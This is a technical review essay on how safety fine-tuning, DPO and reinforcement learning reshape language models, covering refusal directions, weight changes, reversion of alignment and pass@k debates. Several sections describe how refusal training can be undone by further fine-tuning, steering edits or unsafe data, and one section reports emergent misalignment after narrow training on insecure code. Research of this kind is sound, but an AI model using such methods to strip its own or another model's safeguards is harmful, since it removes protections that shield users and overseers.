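The output directions lie largely in what the paper calls the null space of the weights. Strictly, this is the null space of the transposed matrix, which consists of the output directions that the old matrix can't produce from any input. A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the old layer computes

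W(x, y) = (x + y, 0).

Every output lies on the horizontal axis, and the vertical direction is out of reach. A safe input (3, 0) and an unsafe input (2, 1) both give (3, 0), so later layers can't tell them apart. Now let safety training add

ΔW(x, y) = (0, 2y).

The safe input still gives (3, 0), but the unsafe one gives (3, 2). Later layers can use the second number as a signal to refuse.

The first number is still 3 in both cases, so the layer has kept its old result. The mechanism in the paper adds a signal and erases nothing at this layer, which fits the wrapper account well. "Projecting unsafe inputs into the null space" would mean erasing them if the phrase referred to the ordinary null space, which holds inputs such as (1, −1) that W sends to zero.

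The added signal separates the activations into two clusters. For each input, the researchers took the distance to the average unsafe activation minus the distance to the average safe one, which is positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe inputs if the clusters are distinct. The gap was widest in the deeper layers. The unsafe cluster also became elongated. After DPO at the medium rate, a single direction accounted for 62% of its spread (measured by the singular values of its covariance matrix), compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

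An intervention supports the causal part of this account. Jain and colleagues replaced W with W + αΔW and raised α from 0 to 1.5. The clusters moved farther apart as α grew, and behaviour changed mainly on unsafe inputs. For the supervised model, raising α above 1 strengthened refusals with little loss on safe inputs.

They also found that the model's output became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. This follows almost directly from the null token, because a constant output can't vary with the input.

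The paper calls the weight change minimal, but these experiments mostly measure its direction and which inputs it affects. They show that a few directions account for most of the effect, which is weaker than showing that the change is small compared with the old weights. They also do not establish how much the attention heads contribute. The mechanism is fragile, because it fails on inputs that produce too little of the added signal.

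### The same measurements on Llama

Jain and colleagues compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. They wrote around 50 prompts by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, and took 100 of these for evaluation.

| Measurement | Grammar model | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe activations form clusters after training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
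| Clusters move apart as α grows | Yes | Yes | No test |
| ΔW points in directions the old matrix can't produce | Yes, far more than after ordinary fine-tuning | Yes, without that comparison | No test |
| Training moves activations for unsafe inputs further from their old space than those for safe inputs | Yes | Yes | No test |
| ΔW acts mainly on unsafe inputs | Yes | No test | No test |
| Output becomes less sensitive to changes in unsafe inputs | Yes | No test | No test |
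| DPO and unlearning have stronger effects than supervised training | Yes | No test | No test |

The clustering result transfers best. The clusters appear in both chat models but not in the pretrained Llama 2, so the wording of the prompts alone can't explain them. But the Llama prompts are easier to classify than the toy inputs. The published examples pair "design" with both "cycle" and "bomb", but the other unsafe verbs are "hijack", "steal", "injure" and "poison", and the other safe ones include "teach" and "compose". A model could sort most of these by the verb. The Llama test therefore barely tests whether safety depends on how the parts of a prompt combine, which is the main idea the toy data was designed to capture.

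The null-space result is much weaker in Llama than it looks, because of the shape of the matrix. The first MLP matrix in Llama-2 7B maps 4,096 numbers to 11,008, so its outputs span at most 4,096 of the 11,008 dimensions. A random direction would have about 63% of its squared length outside that space, and the sine of its angle to the space, which Jain and colleagues plot, would be about 0.79. Almost any change to the weights should therefore produce a large value.

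The toy matrix has the same problem, since it turns 192 numbers into 768 and a random direction would score about 0.87. But the researchers also fine-tuned a toy model to follow instructions without refusals, and its weight change scored much lower. They found the same pattern in the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers back into 192 and makes a high score by chance much less likely. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the toy result, but the Llama result has no such control.

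Meta never released a version of Llama 2 that was trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse. Jain and colleagues therefore had to define ΔW as the chat model's weights minus the pretrained model's, which they acknowledge hinders the analysis. Their ΔW includes everything Meta taught the model after pretraining, from answering questions to writing in a certain tone, whereas ΔW in the toy model contains only the safety training.

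Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the difference in weights between the chat and base models is specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models, including Llama-2 7B. They fine-tuned the aligned models further, on either mathematics or harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update along the strongest directions of that difference. Both kinds of training were more effective along these directions than along random ones. The strongest directions are therefore ones in which the model learns readily, whatever the subject.

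The result was the same for models that the researchers trained only for safety, including one trained only with DPO. This partly answers the objection that a chat model learns too many things at once. But the safety-trained models started from base models, so they may still have had to learn how to answer a request. The toy model already followed instructions before its safety training.

Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping subspaces, which can be true even if the prompts form separate clusters. For example, two clouds of points, one around (5, 1) and one around (1, 5), can each span the whole plane, so that their subspaces are identical, and a straight line can still separate them. The result is evidence against a separate set of directions reserved for harmful prompts, but it doesn't show that the two groups have the same average.

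The unknown training data limits all of these comparisons. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that refusal varies widely between released chat models, and that undisclosed data and training pipelines make the reasons hard to identify. Even the data used late in pretraining can matter. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), six versions of a model that differed only in this data refused at nearly the same rate after supervised fine-tuning, then diverged under the same DPO recipe. Someone who saw only the finished chat models could easily attribute that difference to the preference training.

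### Preference training compared with supervised training

In the grammar model, DPO and unlearning pushed the clusters further apart than supervised training did, but the three methods seem to make the same kind of change at different strengths. Jain and colleagues could move the weights in a straight line from one safety-trained model to another without losing accuracy on safe inputs. They also made the supervised model's refusals more robust by adding the ΔW from a stronger method.

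The ranking of the methods in the grammar model doesn't reliably carry over to larger models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares activations on 400 benign and adversarial instructions and finds that DPO moved them less than supervised refusal training did, with only modest gains in safety. The researchers who studied the grammar model had searched for settings that brought accuracy close to 100% on both safe and unsafe inputs, so DPO's advantage there probably depends more on those settings than on the method.

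The shape of the change in activations may differ more consistently between supervised safety training and DPO. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) counts the directions needed to describe this change. After supervised safety training, one direction was enough in the first ten layers and again in the last layer. After DPO, the number was still rising at the last layer. The paper conjectures that preference pairs lead to more varied outputs.

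The grammar model couldn't have shown this difference, because every preferred refusal was the same null token. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to refuse 40 chemistry questions and varied only the number of different first tokens in the refusals, from 1 to 16. With more first tokens, the resulting differences in activation spread over more directions. The grammar model's single dominant direction is therefore probably due in part to the null token, though real refusals that nearly all begin with "I'm sorry" would have a similar effect.

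Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison at a larger size in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. For each resulting model, they computed a refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

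In all three models, the directions from plain supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. The direction therefore depended more on whether the answers contained reasoning than on whether the method used preferences. The components behind refusal also varied by model. In Llama, one attention head near the output had the largest effect after supervised training, while the effect after ORPO was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly under both methods, and in Qwen, MLPs had the largest effect under all three methods.

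This comparison is less closely matched than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. The supervised runs used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, but ORPO requires pairs of answers and ran on 11,179 examples drawn from the safety data. The rankings of Gemma's components were also unstable when the researchers resampled the test prompts, with rank correlations of only 0.45 for supervised training and 0.39 for ORPO. They left out online reinforcement learning because a model that generates its own training data can't be matched with the others.

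Labunets used released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B to follow the model from its base version through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, applied in that order. A direction that controls refusal was present after supervised fine-tuning. The directions in all later checkpoints remained closely aligned with it, although its influence on refusals was larger after DPO. In this model, preference training and reinforcement learning apparently strengthened a mechanism that supervised training had already created. The stages differ in data as well as method, so the checkpoints can't show what each method would have done alone.

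The larger change seems to occur between the base model and the first post-trained one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a supervised version from the Tülu 3 project and with Meta's Instruct model. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three, but the base model's refusal direction had little similarity to those of the other two. With the base direction added to activations on harmless prompts, the supervised model refused 85% of them and the Instruct model only 8%. Adding the supervised model's direction instead made the Instruct model refuse 98%.

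The Instruct model doesn't descend from the Tülu 3 model, so it can't have inherited this direction from there. Two separate training programmes produced refusal signals similar enough to be exchanged, and the base model had at most a weak version. This suggests that safety training does more than add a correction to an existing refusal mechanism, though it leaves the representation of truth largely unchanged.

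There is less evidence on RLHF with a learned reward model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited several models to suppress refusal, then trained them with either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. Supervised training largely restored refusal and RLHF did not, which would fit the idea that RLHF changes a model less. But the supervised data contained refusals for the model to copy, while the RLHF runs used only prompts and relied on low scores for harmful answers. A model that almost never refuses gives reinforcement learning few refusals to reward, so the result may depend more on that starting point than on how RLHF changes refusal in an ordinary model.

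## Whether reversion grows with model size and pretraining data

Most of the experiments so far studied fine-tuning at a single model size, so they don't show whether old behaviour becomes easier or harder to bring back as models grow. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied both model size and the amount of pretraining. They trained models towards one behaviour, trained them briefly in the opposite direction, and measured how quickly the first behaviour disappeared. They call a model's tendency to fall back towards its pretraining distribution "elasticity", and report that it increases with both size and pretraining.

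### The elasticity theorem

The theory treats a language model as a compressor. A model that gives a text high probability can encode it in few bits, so a lower prediction loss means better compression. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller dataset used for further training. The theorem uses two ratios: k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is small. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the model's normalized compression rates on D₁ and D₂, then

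dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As D₃ grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. In other words, the change on each dataset is inversely proportional to its size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

Suppose a model has 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 200 million tokens of alignment data, so the ratio k is 10,000. If a short fine-tuning run changes compression of the pretraining text by 0.00001 bits per token, the theorem predicts a change of around 0.1 bits per token on the alignment data (with the constant set to 1). Doubling the pretraining data would double k. Model size isn't part of k, so the theorem gives no reason to expect larger models to revert faster.

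### What the proof assumes

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets jointly, with each dataset weighted by its size. Real models are trained on the datasets in sequence, and the latest data has far more influence than its share of the total would suggest. At k = 10,000, a jointly trained model would give the alignment data a weight of about 0.01% and would hardly follow it. Chat models do follow their alignment data, so the theory leaves out much of what makes fine-tuning work.

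The proof also assumes that the probabilities of different answers follow a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this as their main theoretical limitation, but the inverse relation doesn't depend on it. If a model has minimized its total loss on D₁ and D₂, the gradients of its average losses L₁ and L₂ balance: |D₁|∇L₁ + |D₂|∇L₂ = 0. Any small change in the weights then gives, to first order,

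|D₁| · ΔL₁ = −|D₂| · ΔL₂.

The loss on the smaller dataset therefore changes k times as much, whatever the distribution.

The minus sign is a bigger problem for the theorem, in which both compression rates move in the same direction. Ji and colleagues interpret this as worse compression on both datasets, but near a joint optimum, a small change that worsens compression on one dataset has to improve it on the other. The signs match because the proof drops a term about as large as the result it keeps. With that term restored, their assumptions imply that adding a little unrelated data makes the fit to pretraining text slightly worse and the fit to alignment data better, because the new data makes pretraining less dominant. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect behaviour learned from a small dataset to change easily, but it doesn't show that the behaviour moves back towards pretraining.

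It is also unclear how to apply the theorem to RLHF. A model in reinforcement learning generates new answers throughout training, so there is no fixed alignment dataset whose size could serve as |D₂|.

### Training back and training forward

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In the first, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 8B on three equal portions of a dataset and saved a checkpoint after each. They collected answers from each checkpoint, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones ("forward") and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones ("back").

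Training a model back toward an earlier checkpoint gave a lower loss than training it forward toward a later one in all 27 comparisons across models, datasets and pairs of checkpoints. The gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. For the first two checkpoints of Llama-2 7B on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward.

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model tends to revert, because some text is easier to predict. Even a perfect copy of the checkpoint that wrote the answers would have some loss on them, and that minimum can differ between checkpoints. Subtracting it would have made the comparison fairer. All the checkpoints also come from one pass of supervised fine-tuning, so reverting here means undoing part of that pass, which is a much smaller change than returning to the pretrained model.

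The second experiment tested what Ji and colleagues call rebound. They trained Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers from the BeaverTails safety dataset in the other. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores worsened faster and ended up worse than those of models with less positive training. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off.

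A higher starting score can't by itself explain why the models with more positive training ended up lower. But a model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews has also had more training in writing reviews generally, which may help it learn to write unfavourable ones. A control model trained on the same number of neutral reviews would have tested this explanation. The result also fits poorly with the theorem, which implies that more alignment data should make the alignment behaviour harder to change.

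### Larger models and longer pretraining

Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern with more pretraining data, both at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens and at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion.

Faster learning in larger models would produce much the same curves. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn a new behaviour, so the 7-billion-parameter model may have learned to write negative reviews sooner, and its score then had less room to fall. The same size pattern appeared when negative training came first and positive training second, which would also be expected if larger models learn faster. In their toy experiments, Jain and colleagues controlled for this by timing how long a model that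 had never had the old ability took to learn it. The equivalent here would be to train a base model of each size directly on the negative data, but the smallest amount of positive training any model received was 1,000 examples.

In an appendix, Ji and colleagues also tested DPO, which they describe as an RLHF algorithm. They used it only for the reverse step, after supervised training in the forward direction, and no model learned from sampled answers and a reward. They also observed rebound in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 on film reviews, but this doesn't show that rebound is stronger at that size than in smaller models. All the measurements are of outputs or losses, so they don't show where in the network the old behaviour persists.

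### Does more alignment rebound faster?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) later reproduced the quick reversal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but not its dependence on the amount of earlier training. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, they trained base models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level regardless of how long the first stage had lasted. Models trained to misbehave also returned to normal after a few steps on benign data.

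Their theory explains reversal without any reference to pretraining. In supervised training, the gradient at the model's output is π − p, the model's probabilities minus those in the training data. Huang and colleagues separate the effects of the two terms and call the part that comes from π the rebound force. In the simplest case it is

−π⁺ · Σaᵢ² + π⁻ · Σbᵢ²,

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of an aligned and an unaligned answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of each next token within those two kinds of answer. The sum of squares is 1 if every answer starts with the same token and 0.1 if ten starts are equally likely.

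If a model refuses 90% of the time and its other answers have ten equally likely openings, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89 when every refusal starts with the same token. It is only −0.08 when refusals also have ten equally likely openings. In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B likewise lost safety faster when their refusals followed a fixed template, even if the later training used only ordinary instructions. Repetition itself may therefore make refusals fragile, whatever the model learned in pretraining.

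Huang and colleagues picked reversed checkpoints whose safety scores matched the original baseline and trained them on safe answers again. Models that had spent longer in the first stage of alignment training relearned safety faster. That training had a lasting effect that the safety score didn't capture, so what fine-tuning adds seems to persist, as does what it suppresses.

*LoX* (2025) found that more alignment training made safety more durable. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against a model aligned on 22,500 examples and 15% of the time against one aligned on 65,600. Ji and colleagues instead trained directly against the earlier behaviour. More alignment training may protect against incidental damage without making the alignment hard to reverse deliberately.

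Reinforcement learning for beneficial traits may partly protect a model even against later fine-tuning on harmful data. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports on models that were fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Compliance with a written specification of good behaviour fell by 0.16 in a model that had first gone through this reinforcement learning, and by 0.27 in one that had not. Scores on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07 and 0.46, respectively. The paper calls this result preliminary. The comparison model had less training overall, so the difference may come from the amount of training rather than the traits it rewarded.

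### Tests on models of up to 671 billion parameters

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that large models are easier to disturb. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using secure code as a control. The effect correlated with model size (r = 0.67). Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 showed it in both training runs. Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning also lost more alignment.

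The misbehaviour may not be a return to earlier behaviour, even though this looks like rebound growing with size. Two base models, which had little or no assistant training to lose, also became misaligned in one of their two runs, so the narrow training must have drawn out or created their bad behaviour. The learning rate also differed by model, and the open models with a consistent effect come from only two families.

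DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before the wider misbehaviour appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid that misbehaviour by stopping training early. The size effect therefore applies to a fixed amount of training, and larger models may simply reach the harmful stage sooner.

In more ordinary fine-tuning, however, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent relation between model size and loss of abilities. The researchers trained seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data, and compared dozens of measures before and after. Supervised training caused the largest losses, and DPO afterwards partly reversed them, which suggests that some of the lost abilities had only been suppressed.

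Average scores can hide such losses. Thede and colleagues found that, after legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 0.4% on a test of factual knowledge but lost 16.4% on a measure of multilingual ability.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, instead of using averages. They then subtracted the number expected from guessing. If accuracy on four-option questions fell from 80% to 70%, guessing alone would produce a change from correct to incorrect on about 2% of all questions.

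Harmon and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones forgot somewhat less during instruction tuning and during continued pretraining on code or mathematics. They found no single factor that explained how much already instruction-tuned models forgot during extensive further training in reasoning. Their results support the idea that pretrained knowledge persists better in larger models. The results don't show that larger models return to their pretrained behaviour faster, since a model can keep both its pretrained knowledge and its assistant training.

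Pretraining can also affect behaviour after a fairly realistic amount of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models pretrained on different kinds of text about AI. All of them then had the same supervised training on about 4 billion tokens, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs. Models pretrained on more positive accounts of AI still behaved better than the baseline. This is far more post-training than the 10,000 examples in the rebound experiments, although here pretraining and post-training pushed behaviour in the same direction.

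### Circuits in small and large models

Behaviour alone can't show whether a mechanism stays localized as models grow. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a simple task, such as making a verb agree with its subject or working out who received something in a sentence. They didn't study fine-tuning, but their results show how much a circuit can change during ordinary training.

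Individual attention heads changed roles while performance stayed steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped predict the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, weakened late in training just as a different head began doing the same task.

The algorithm for identifying the recipient changed much less. Tigges and colleagues worked out its three steps from the finished model, then measured how much each step contributed at earlier checkpoints. The contributions were generally above 50% and didn't shift suddenly when heads changed roles. Larger models used broadly the same steps, with small differences in the heads involved. The contribution measure can miss other routes to the answer, but the results suggest that a new set of heads after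 fine-tuning needn't mean a new algorithm, since heads are also replaced when a model just continues its pretraining.

Larger models had steadier and larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of circuit components was 0.9 for comparing years, 0.72 for identifying recipients and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing pronouns. These correlations were computed from at most six model sizes, so all but the first could easily be due to chance.

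A circuit can also gain components and still become a smaller part of the network. By the counting rule used earlier for GPT-2, the 70-million-parameter Pythia has about 3,600 connections and the 1.4-billion-parameter version has about 232,000, or 64 times as many. If a circuit's share of the connections were ten times smaller in the larger model, removing it would still mean removing about six times as many connections.

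Architecture could matter more than size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed attention heads one at a time until performance on a task fell by 80%. For a simple copying task, this took 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only 6 in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Groups of heads in Qwen share some of their computations, as is common in recent large models, and Venkatesh suggests that this concentrates its circuits.

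Those counts are hard to compare. Removing one shared part in Qwen2.5-7B affects seven heads at once, whereas Pythia's heads share no parts. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both identifying recipients and recalling facts was in the first layer. Damage there might disrupt almost everything the model does and so reveal little about any particular task. The two families also had different training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

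### Persistence without a single place to cut

Together, these studies suggest that persistence may strengthen as models grow while localization weakens, at least in the sense that more parts are involved. A suppressed ability in a large model could then return after a little training even if deleting a few neurons would not restore it. In the toy experiments, retraining revived abilities more reliably than pruning did at high learning rates. Neither trend is well established, though, and the evidence on circuits comes mostly from pretrained models doing simple tasks.

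A change can also be spread across many layers and still be simple. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They froze the original weights and learned only a few numbers, which controlled fixed patterns of change across the layers. On six mathematics tests, learning 13 numbers gave the 7-billion-parameter model about two-thirds of the improvement it got from training all its weights. For the 3-billion-parameter model, learning 16 numbers gave less than a third.

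Morris and colleagues found more generally that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to nearly match full training. Thirteen numbers can't hold much new mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. This is good evidence that training elicited existing abilities, and that elicitation gets easier as models grow. It is little help in judging whether the changes are localized, because each number can alter weights throughout the network. Full training may also make changes that the restricted version doesn't need.

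Some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 76% on school mathematics problems in one of the paper's evaluations and 88% in another. With 13 parameters trained, it scored about 91% or 92%. The results on harder tests are more convincing. On problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, the score rose from 30% to 54.5%.

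A more direct test of localization is to train only a chosen circuit. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), supervised training on arithmetic worked best when the circuit included 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of those available. Smaller circuits left out components that the model didn't yet use for arithmetic but could learn to use. The components that perform a task before fine-tuning are therefore a poor guide to which ones fine-tuning will need to change.

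## Reinforcement learning in small controlled worlds and in long runs

The models that learned to count b's did so by imitating correct answers on one narrow task. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model tries, which suggests that it should mostly amplify abilities the model already has. But long training might overcome this limit if each thing the model learns makes it likely enough to try new answers.

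### Elicitation, creation and pass@k

Post-training elicits a capability when it makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already produce, and creates one when it makes new behaviour reachable. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking it could already produce any proof or program. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore use "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it shifts probability within this set and creation if it changes the set.

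On this definition, the boundary between creating a capability and eliciting one depends on the budget as well as the model. It isn't the same as the distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning, because supervised training on a stronger model's demonstrations can create a capability, while reinforcement learning that stays close to its starting model may only elicit one.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

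pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average. Its pass@1 is 0.5%, so a single attempt would almost always make it look incapable. But its pass@200 is 63%, and its pass@1,000 is 99.3%.

When scores are averaged over many problems, the better of two models at k = 1 can become the worse one as k, the number of tries per problem, grows. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems once in 200 tries on average, while a trained model solves 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the base model about 0.5%. With 1,000 tries, the trained model still solves 60%, but the base model solves about 99.3%. Training has made the model far more useful but has also narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

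A score of zero is harder to interpret. If a model fails all 1,000 tries, its success rate is probably below about 0.3%, but it may not be zero. Pass@k also measures only outputs, so a model that can carry out every step of a solution may still score zero because it never puts the steps together.

### The 2025 dispute over large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics models included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on the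 Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

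| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points. By then, at 128 problems per step, the model had seen each training problem about 29 times. Some of the drop in pass@256 may therefore come from overfitting to a small set of problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

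A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

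Their claim that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning is less secure. It rests partly on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most likely answers. But this test used only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. One token with a probability of one in a thousand raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 0.7%.

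Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which counts against the usual argument that the penalty preserves variety. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. A Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 kept a pass@k well above its base model's as k grew.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. A month later, *ProRL* (2025), from an NVIDIA-led group, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling.

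In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's approach to long training in detail. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty no longer held the model near its starting point.

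Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. Even without that problem, single-attempt scores can't distinguish eliciting existing abilities from creating new ones. The starting model, which ProRL also used, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so distillation may have widened the range of problems it could solve before reward training began.

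*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, then tested ProRL's models with up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 16,384 per logic puzzle. The second released version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Chance can't explain that imbalance, because two identical models would each solve about as many questions that the other missed. For a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 reasoning model, the counts were 16 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

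On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, the model trained with ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model even at the largest numbers of attempts. In another version of graph colouring, the trained model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so this very large first-attempt gain came from elicitation alone.

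The losses in mathematics are less reliable than they look because models can reach correct answers by guessing. With 8,192 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve more than 99.9% of the problems in as many attempts. ProRL's final answers also varied less than its starting model's, which gave it fewer chances to hit the right number by luck. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false passes can affect results at these sample sizes. However, correct programs are much harder to guess, and Yue and colleagues also saw base models overtake trained ones in programming.

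Wu and colleagues also trained one model in two ways on the same dataset. Supervised fine-tuning kept or widened the range of problems the model could solve on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, narrowed it on four. The earlier evidence that reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than supervised training therefore doesn't extend to this range.

Members of the ProRL team also replied to this in *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), arguing that training had sampled too few answers per problem. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, 92% of groups of 16 answers contain no success, compared with 8% of groups of 512. Their analysis also suggests why small groups narrow a model. When most of the sampled answers earn a reward, making them more likely lowers the probability of answers the model didn't sample, including other correct ones.

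ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps with 16 answers per problem, and its mathematics scores fell with further training. When Liu and colleagues continued from that point with 512 answers per problem, the scores rose again, so the plateau was partly due to the training method. But a rising average score doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems that the original model couldn't.

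### Rewriting strings with a known grammar

Neither side in this dispute knew exactly what was in its models' pretraining data, so a solution that looked new might have come from that data. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by pretraining models on controlled data.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an artificial language of 20 letters in which each letter can expand into one or more longer strings. If "a" can expand into "qs", then "qs" can also contract to "a". They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on random chains of these steps, each applying a single rule. The model learned the individual rules and got some practice applying several in a row, but it never saw a step that merged two rules or a chain directed at a goal.

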